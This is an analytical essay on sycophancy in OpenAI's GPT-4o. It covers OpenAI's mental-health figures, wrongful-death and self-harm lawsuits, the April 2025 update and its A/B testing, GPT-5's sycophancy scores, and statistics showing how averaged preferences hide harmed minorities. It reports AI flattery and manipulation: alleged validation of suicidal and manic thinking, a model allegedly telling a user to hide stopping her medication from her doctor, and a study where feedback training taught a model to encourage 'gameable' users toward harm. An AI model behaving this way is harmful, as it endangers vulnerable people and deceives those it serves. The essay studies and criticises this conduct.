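The estimates are very uncertain because these signs are rare. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 healthy users as possibly psychotic or manic. Of the 7 in 10,000 that OpenAI reported, only about 2 would be real cases, or about 160,000 people a week. The software may also miss people, particularly those whose delusions sound plausible or who never mention them.

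The figures show that many people in a fragile state were using a service whose manner OpenAI had designed for everybody. They don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of these users would have been in crisis even if they had never used it, and some may have received useful help.

OpenAI also asked mental health clinicians to compare GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 52 per cent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer in those about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o failed in everyday use.

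### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to harm by agreeing with or encouraging people in a fragile state. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames misuse and unauthorised use of the product. Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, also in August 2025. The lawyers in that case allege that ChatGPT intensified his mental health crisis and didn't direct him to professional help.

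More lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their clients had first used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes such as schoolwork, recipes and research. If so, the way someone first uses a chatbot may be a poor predictor of how they will use it later.

In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI over a suicide attempt, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that he had told ChatGPT about intense delusions and alleges that it drove him deeper into them.

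The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed a suit on 27 October 2026 that names GPT-4o. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o wrote a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, told her not to mention the reduction to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model she used. When IBTimes UK published its report, the company had not yet answered the complaint in court, and the case was joining a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o.

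If these allegations are true, several things combined to make the replies dangerous. Wan had a serious condition, the conversations continued for weeks, and the chatbot gave her practical instructions as well as sympathy and discouraged her from consulting the people best able to correct it. The same encouragement to question a prescription could have helped another patient raise side effects with a doctor.

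Other suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT more generally. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that eight states have sued over harm to users, including teenagers.

Lawsuits are poor evidence of how often such harm happens, because people rarely sue over mild harm and never sue because a chatbot helped them. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose which messages to quote, and the complete conversations may look different to a court.

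### Reported benefits

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online posts and replies about using chatbots for emotional support. Users valued a chatbot that was always available, let them speak anonymously and gave them a safe place to vent. Some used it to organise their thoughts or get advice. Many had turned to it when they were lonely or upset and were not getting enough support from the people around them. These are believable accounts of real needs, but people chose to post them and nobody checked how the writers were doing months later. Some posts also described emotional dependency.

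The best-supported benefit is that people feel better right after a conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones on a 100-point scale, although the difference shrank over the month. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one. Even a brief improvement in mood has some value for a person having a bad evening.

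There is much less evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness in the longer term. Loneliness fell slightly during the MIT trial, but the trial had no chatbot-free group, so the season or the holidays might have caused the change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. The trial found no overall difference between the two groups in loneliness, social health or relationships.

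Some people in that trial may still have benefited. Those who wanted more social connection tended to see the companion as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported more positive effects on their dealings with others. The word-game group showed no such pattern. This pattern is weaker evidence than a difference between the two groups would be, because the researchers did not assign anyone to want connection, and people who are fond of a chatbot may credit it with improvements that would have happened anyway.

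The most serious benefit users report is help with suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a study of students who used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Some said the chatbot eased their suicidal thoughts, and these students were more likely than other users to be depressed. About 90 per cent of the wider sample were lonely, far more than in comparable groups of students. If these students are right, the chatbot helped some of its most vulnerable users. But the study relied on what users remembered and believed, and could not include anyone who had died. It would be wrong to dismiss their accounts while accepting those in the lawsuits, since neither set has a comparison group.

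Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, may benefit for different reasons. A chatbot doesn't get impatient when someone asks the same question six times, and it can help them work out what a colleague meant or rehearse a difficult phone call. A steady, friendly tone may make this easier, and a sudden change of model may be especially disruptive for someone who relies on predictability. This is all plausible, but none of the trials described here reports separate results for neurodivergent people. They may also differ among themselves, since some prefer plain, literal answers to warm ones.

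The evidence for the benefits is similar in kind to the evidence for the severe harms. Individual accounts of both can be detailed and convincing, while trials in the general population find small average effects. The trials are too short and their participants too healthy to rule out either large benefits for some isolated people or serious harm to a few.

### Slight harm to many people

Two groups of experiments suggest that sycophancy can affect people with no obvious vulnerability, as well as people in crisis. If so, it may not be enough for OpenAI to protect people in crisis and leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else.

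In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, people liked sycophantic advice and became less willing to make amends after receiving it. The researchers did not recruit people for being vulnerable, and the effect changed little after they accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI. In a further experiment, they told 801 people that identically worded advice came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it affected them just as much. Those who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

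Cheng and colleagues also examined the messages people wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75 per cent of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received sycophantic advice. The harm from a missing apology is usually small, but part of it falls on someone who never used the chatbot.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of sycophancy because the other version of the chatbot disapproved of what the person had done instead of staying neutral. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

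Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem in their three-week trial by including a neutral chatbot. They recruited 1,364 American adults, matched to the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the trial tested agreement rather than warmth. Every topic involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so agreement was more likely than usual to do harm.

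At the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They were also closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

The effect is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot made no difference. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice changed clearly. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt as understood by others as before, were no less intellectually humble and did not clearly think more highly of themselves.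 Their emotional well-being was no worse than that of the other chatbot groups.

However, the effects on the main outcomes were about the same for people with strong and weak social networks, for more and less agreeable people, and for those who did and did not already trust AI advice. This makes it harder to attribute the results to a few lonely or gullible participants. A small group could still account for much of the average if its members shared something the researchers did not measure, such as a history of mania.

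The trial also gives a possible explanation for the lower satisfaction. People using the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. Friends may seem less understanding when a chatbot seems to understand everything at once and never objects, so the feature people enjoy may also make the rest of their social lives slightly less satisfying.

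In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. About 55 per cent chose the sycophantic version, and the rest chose one that stayed neutral or argued with them. Those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

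## What OpenAI's measurements showed before each decision

Ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies and recorded which one the user preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning but did very well with users, so engineers kept relying on the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

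Low (2025) reposts a passage from the same article about the effect on daily active users, the number of people who use ChatGPT on a given day. Someone who worked on the model called this effect a "'wow' bump". But people who come back for flattery raise that number as much as people who come back for good advice.

OpenAI had figures like these and some others when it released the April 2025 update, replaced GPT-4o that August, and retired it the following February.

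### The April 2025 update

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, which OpenAI still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had made the model sycophantic, an effect that testing each change separately could easily miss.

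OpenAI then reviewed the finished model in several ways:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on prepared sets of tasks, such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions about suicide or health | Good enough for release | Harm from flattering a well-meaning user |
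| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |
| Hands-on testing | The impressions of experienced staff | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | How many users would mind |

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in the A/B test, OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on users, and the clear winner was one that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

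By then the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI pays attention to it because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back. That inference is often fair, but it is less reliable for a flattering chatbot, which people may choose for reasons other than useful advice, as they seemed to in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

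OpenAI describes its A/B measures as "aggregate metrics", meaning they combine the results of everyone in the test. They could show that HH was popular overall, but not who disliked it or whom it might harm. A larger test of the same kind would have measured popularity more precisely but still not have detected sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect it.

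Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH seemed off, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This discussion may never have become a formal finding, but if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

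OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called the release the wrong decision. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the staff who had used the model. That seems right in this case, though OpenAI doesn't say how often staff had raised false alarms before. A test for sycophancy would have given the staff firmer evidence. OpenAI was still developing one, while its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022.

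OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and its most vocal users complained right away. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

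The A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked, despite the complaints. People who post about a chatbot's flattery are not a random sample of users, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many users disliked HH.

The rollback also left GPT-4o somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its replies as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. GG may also be the March version whose weights the opensource4o coalition wants. If so, the coalition is asking for a model that Altman considered too sycophantic.

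OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

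In its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that becomes tiresome after a week, but it would not help someone who stays satisfied for months with a chatbot that is making their life worse, because long-term satisfaction still measures how much users like the chatbot.

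### GPT-5's sycophancy scores

By August OpenAI had its tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that came out with the model, compares GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o. The fast version of GPT-5, which took over most of GPT-4o's work, did much better on both tests:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, slower reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of messages (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
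| Sycophancy in live traffic, free users | Baseline | 69% lower | Not given |
| Sycophancy in live traffic, paid users | Baseline | 75% lower | Not given |

For the first test, OpenAI picked messages that resembled real ones and were likely to provoke a bad reply. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Because of how OpenAI picked the messages, these are not rates for ordinary conversations.

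The live results come from early A/B tests and are closer to everyday use, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and gives no starting rate. For free users of GPT-5, the rate of sycophantic replies would be about 3 in 100 if GPT-4o's rate was 10 in 100, or about 3 in 1,000 if it was 1 in 100.

OpenAI took a random sample of replies, so someone who receives 200 replies a day was a hundred times as likely to appear in it as someone who receives two. This is a sensible way to measure how often ChatGPT flatters, but it doesn't show whether sycophancy fell for the people most at risk. OpenAI reports separate results only for free and paying users. Sycophancy fell more for paying users, and a few days later they were also the only ones who could go back to GPT-4o.

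The comparison with GPT-4o may make GPT-5 look a little better than it was. If GPT-4o still had some of GG's sycophancy that summer, it was a fairly easy standard to beat.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Zvi accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large short-term improvement, but worries that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing. If the grading software also misses subtle flattery, the score will improve more than the model does. But Kirgis and colleagues, who did not use OpenAI's score, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the improvement was probably real.

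GPT-5 was also more accurate than GPT-4o. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, the share of factual claims containing errors was 26 per cent lower, and the share of replies with a major error was 44 per cent lower. OpenAI had good reason to expect that most people would get better answers.

OpenAI also expected users to like the new manner. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis, and said using it should feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". Many users thought they had lost a friend, and Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that they compared GPT-5 to an "overworked secretary".

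OpenAI could not have predicted the backlash from the published sycophancy results, because they don't measure warmth. A model can get a low sycophancy score by disagreeing kindly or by being curt. The results also don't show how much users in the A/B tests liked GPT-5. Even if most of them had loved it, that would have been a reason to make GPT-5 the default, but not to remove GPT-4o from the menu.

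Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said within a week that the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o had surprised him. In an interview for *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), he called it a "miss" not to have kept offering the model, at least for a while.

OpenAI had known for months that attachment might be a problem. In May it was researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of its release process. In the August system card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that it was still working on its tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists new tests for emotional reliance that the company created for an October update. OpenAI removed GPT-4o about two months before it had a release test for the kind of attachment that many of the protesters described.

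Altman nevertheless offered an estimate in August, telling reporters that "way under" 1 per cent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so 1 per cent would be 7 million people, and even a tenth of that would be 700,000.

### Record use during the protest

Altman answered criticism of the launch partly with usage figures. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he cited daily records and said API traffic had doubled in 48 hours. He had earlier said on X that it doubled in 24 hours, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. The surge had made the service less stable, so some of the developers who contributed to it may have had a poor experience.

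The protest was real, but it was compatible with record use. ChatGPT had grown from about 500 million weekly users in late April to about 700 million in early August, or roughly 2 million a day. At that rate it would set records often, and several hundred thousand people could have left in disgust on one day while total use still reached a new high.

Using ChatGPT that week also didn't mean that someone preferred GPT-5. People on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o, and paying users had to wait until OpenAI restored it. Daily user counts included people who opened the app only to complain to GPT-5 about itself.

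The technology news site The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had begun to slow with GPT-5's release. ChatGPT had reached a record 910 million weekly users, but OpenAI's leaders had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told all employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

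The colder manner may well have contributed to this slowdown, but users also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they had expected, and Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up again after GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Since those models were both warmer and better at workplace tasks, the recovery doesn't show which improvement people had been waiting for.

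### The 0.1 per cent of users

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, one reason it gave was that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day. It did not define "users", and most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. A PCMag article reproduced in APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that people on the free plan had to move to GPT-5.2.

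Measuring use as a share of all users will make any option limited to paying customers look unpopular. If 5 per cent of users pay, the share choosing GPT-4o each day could not have risen above 5 per cent, even if every paying user had chosen it.

To estimate how popular it was among people who could choose it, one needs the number of users and the share who paid. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025) puts the paying share at roughly 5 per cent in July 2025, or about 35 million people on the Plus and Pro plans. That figure comes from a news report that Reuters could not verify. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of all weekly users, and the paying share had not changed by January, the calculation is:

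- 0.1 per cent of 800 million is 800,000 people a day.
- 5 per cent of 800 million is 40 million paying users.
- 800,000 out of 40 million is 2 per cent, or one paying user in fifty.

The last result, 0.1 per cent divided by 5 per cent, is 2 per cent whatever the total number of users, as long as both percentages refer to the same group of people. It depends heavily on the share of users who pay. If that share were 2 per cent, as Zvi's collection implies, the result would be one paying user in twenty.

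More recent figures support a share of at least 5 per cent. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published two weeks after the retirement, reports more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, as well as over 9 million paying business users. OpenAI does not break down the subscribers by plan, so some of them may not have been able to select GPT-4o.

Other meanings of "users" give quite different results:

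| What 0.1% might refer to | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of paying users |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million weekly users, of whom 40 million pay | 800,000 | 2% |
| 900 million weekly users, with 50 million consumer subscribers | 900,000 | 1.8% |
| 900 million weekly users, with 59 million consumer and business payers | 900,000 | 1.5% |
| 100 million daily users, with 40 million payers in total | 100,000 | 0.25% |
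| 40 million paying users only | 40,000 | 0.1% |

The estimate of 100 million daily users, from Quiroz-Gutierrez, is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people a day were already using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. With 300 million daily users, 0.1 per cent would be 300,000 people. OpenAI may well have meant a share of daily users, because it was describing what people chose each day. The 2 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate but not an established fact.

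A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally. If 800,000 people chose it on a typical day, and each used it two days a week, about 2.8 million people used it in a week. And the percentage counts someone who asked GPT-4o for a recipe the same as someone who talked to it for six hours, so it can't show how much any user would lose.

Low use is still a fair reason to stop supporting a product, even one that some customers love. If the 2 per cent estimate is right, 98 per cent of paying users did not choose GPT-4o on a given day. Keeping an old model available takes computing capacity and staff time that could go to models that far more people use. OpenAI was short of capacity at least in August 2025, when Altman told reporters that the shortage kept it from offering models it had that were better than GPT-5. Many of GPT-4o's remaining users may also have adapted to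 GPT-5.2 without much trouble.

In its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026, OpenAI again cited limited usage as the reason for removing models from ChatGPT, this time o3 and GPT-4.5. But it gave o3 users 90 days' notice and GPT-4.5 users 30, compared with 15 for GPT-4o users. Low usage can justify retiring a model, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's users, who were the most attached to their model, got the least notice.

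Safety might have been a better reason to move quickly, since the clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 for OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's replies worse in difficult conversations. OpenAI did not make that argument in its announcement. If it had, the number of people still using GPT-4o would have strengthened the case for removing it.

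## How an average hides two groups of users

When OpenAI tested the April 2025 update on users, it combined their reactions into overall figures, which looked good. An overall figure can be accurate and still describe hardly any of the users it covers. An example with invented numbers shows how.

### One win rate, many populations

Suppose 70 per cent of users pick a warm reply over a plain one 60 per cent of the time, and the other 30 per cent pick it 35 per cent of the time. The warm reply's win rate is:

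0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.42 + 0.105 = 0.525, or 52.5 per cent.

The developer would see warm replies picked 52.5 per cent of the time if every user were nearly indifferent and picked them at that rate, or if 52.5 per cent of users always picked them and the rest never did. The choice of default hardly matters in the first case, but in the second a warm default gives almost half of all users a manner they never choose.

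Repeated comparisons by the same people help separate these cases. If each person makes only one comparison, a million more would only confirm the 52.5 per cent average. If each user made 20 comparisons and everyone were nearly indifferent, the number of warm choices per user would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. With two groups making up 70 and 30 per cent of users, it would be about 3.2, because the larger group averages 12 warm choices and the smaller 7.

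The win rate also doesn't show how much users would gain from a choice of manner. If everyone gets the warm reply, users get their preferred reply 52.5 per cent of the time. If each group gets the manner it usually prefers, that rises to 61.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.65).

The result also depends on who takes the test. In this example, the warm reply wins only if the group that likes warmth makes up more than 60 per cent of the sample. With equal groups, its win rate is 47.5 per cent, so the plain reply wins even though nobody's taste has changed.

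Real samples of chatbot conversations differ. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts two public collections. One comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other, WildChat, comes from a free service that people used for everyday tasks. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined requests. A win rate from such a site mostly reflects the preferences of people who like testing chatbots, and a short test gives them little time to come to like a friendly manner or tire of it.

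*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the development of a social chatbot, describes a new version that scored very differently on two samples. A reward model rated it above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7 per cent on internal traffic. In an A/B test, the new version barely changed the number of people using the chatbot but reduced how much they used it by 2.9 per cent. The developers concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two samples, which an average would hide, as a warning.

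### Mild likes and serious losses

A vote records which reply someone prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most students benefit slightly, while some low-income students never learn how they could afford to go.

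Suppose leaving out the grant raises the outcome by 1 point for each of the 80 per cent with high incomes and lowers it by 20 points for each of the others. Leaving it out wins 80 per cent of the votes but lowers the average outcome by 3.2 points (0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 20).

Votes contain some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose more consistently when they care more. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, someone who values one reply d points more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). That probability is 73 per cent when d is 1, 95 per cent when d is 3 and almost 100 per cent when d is 10, so once a preference is fairly strong, making it stronger barely changes the votes.

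The table compares two invented populations in which 80 per cent of users gain 1 point from a warm reply and the rest lose points.

| | The others lose 3 points | The others lose 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the warm reply | 59.4% | 58.5% |
| Average effect on users | +0.2 | −1.2 |

The warm reply goes from helping people on average to harming them, but its win rate falls by less than one percentage point. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank replies by their average value to users, even with unlimited data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about users whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, citing a proof by Gölz and colleagues that with one comparison per user, every method falls short of the best possible average in some cases.

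Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons usually rank replies correctly if people's hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every reply. That may be roughly true of two explanations of how to descale a kettle, but it is less likely for a warm reply that some people love and others can't stand.

Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Even a perfect measure of how strongly users feel would miss a loss they haven't noticed.

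### Rare harm in a large test

Suppose an A/B test gives the old model to 100,000 users and the new one to another 100,000. In each group, 500 users (0.5 per cent) are vulnerable. During the test, the old model seriously harms 2 per cent of its vulnerable users, and the new one seriously harms 4 per cent. No other users are harmed, and the developer counts every case correctly.

- Old model: 500 × 0.02 = 10 cases.
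- New model: 500 × 0.04 = 20 cases.
- z-score: (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8.

The z-score is the difference divided by the amount that chance would typically produce. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its z-score is at least 1.96, which chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Here the harm has doubled, but the z-score is below 1.96. Real counts would vary around 10 and 20, so a test of this size would detect the doubling a little less than half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 235,000 users in each group.

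A developer that reads "not significant" as "safe" would be seriously mistaken. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one fewer case to 21 more, so the result is compatible with both no change and a tripling. If these invented rates applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the doubling would mean 80,000 extra cases. The test's average satisfaction score could still rise, because it mostly reflects the other 99.5 per cent of users.

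Imperfect detection makes the problem much worse. If the software also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, each group gains about 100 false cases. The developer sees about 110 cases in one group and 120 in the other, and the z-score drops to about 0.7. The developer would now need about 1.8 million users in each group for the same 80 per cent chance.

### What a reward model learns from mixed ratings

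Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden because developers pool ratings anonymously, and the rater's mood or interpretation of the instructions can be hidden too. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes randomly chosen pairs, unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

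Suppose users can receive a warm, a middling or a plain reply. Sixty per cent of them like the warm reply best, then the middling one, then the plain one. The other 40 per cent like the middling reply best, then the plain one, then the warm one.

- The warm reply beats the middling one 60 per cent of the time and the plain one 60 per cent of the time. Its Borda count is 60 per cent.
- The middling reply beats the warm one 40 per cent of the time and the plain one every time. Its Borda count is 70 per cent.
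- The plain reply beats the warm one 40 per cent of the time and never beats the middling one. Its Borda count is 20 per cent.

The middling reply gets the highest score, even though 60 per cent of users prefer the warm one to it. The plain reply is nobody's first choice, but if the developer drops it from the comparisons, the warm reply wins by 60 to 40.

This happens because a reward model has to describe every comparison with a single score for each reply. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for the middling reply, 1.24 for the warm one and 0 for the plain one. Those scores imply the following predictions:

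| Comparison | Actual votes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Warm against middling | 60% choose warm | 42% choose warm |
| Warm against plain | 60% choose warm | 78% choose warm |
| Middling against plain | 100% choose middling | 82% choose middling |

The first prediction has the wrong winner, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct it.

A developer might sensibly choose the Borda winner, the middling reply, as a compromise, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank the warm reply last. But the developer should know that it is making this choice, and that which replies are compared can decide the outcome.

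*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists dissatisfied majorities, erased minorities and dishonest ratings among the failures to expect. Here, the 60 per cent who love warmth could make the warm reply win by pretending to like the middling reply least, which would lower the middling reply's Borda count to 40 per cent. Campaigners who press thumbs-down on every reply from a new model could have a similar effect.

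The voting rule can change with the training method. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the rule follows from the formula developers use to penalise wrong predictions, so they could change the rule by choosing a different formula. How developers collect ratings also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair. But a majority rule still ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another.

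Another option is to stop choosing a single winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a model that always picks the same reply cannot reflect disagreement, and proposes training models to give replies in proportion to the population's preferences. For the three replies above, that could mean answering warmly 60 per cent of the time. This is fair in theory, but if the model didn't know who it was talking to, each user would get a chatbot whose manner kept changing.

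### A model that treats a minority differently

So far the model has given everyone the same kind of reply. A model that can tell users apart may harm a few of them while treating the rest well.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether thumbs data could produce a sycophantic model, five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most of these users rewarded sound advice. The others, called "gameable" because harmful replies could get a good rating from them, rewarded encouragement to give in. The model also saw a short description of each user's character, which suggested either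 independence or gullibility.

Training produced a model that encouraged the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. The model behaved the same way when the gameable users' descriptions contained other clues instead of calling them gullible.

An invented example shows why the average looks sound. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice at 80 points and harmful encouragement at 0, while gameable users rate good advice at 40 and harmful encouragement at 100. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone good advice averages 79.2 points. A model that gives gameable users harmful encouragement and everyone else good advice averages 80.4. The developer sees a gain of 1.2 points, and 98 per cent of users get the same good advice as before.

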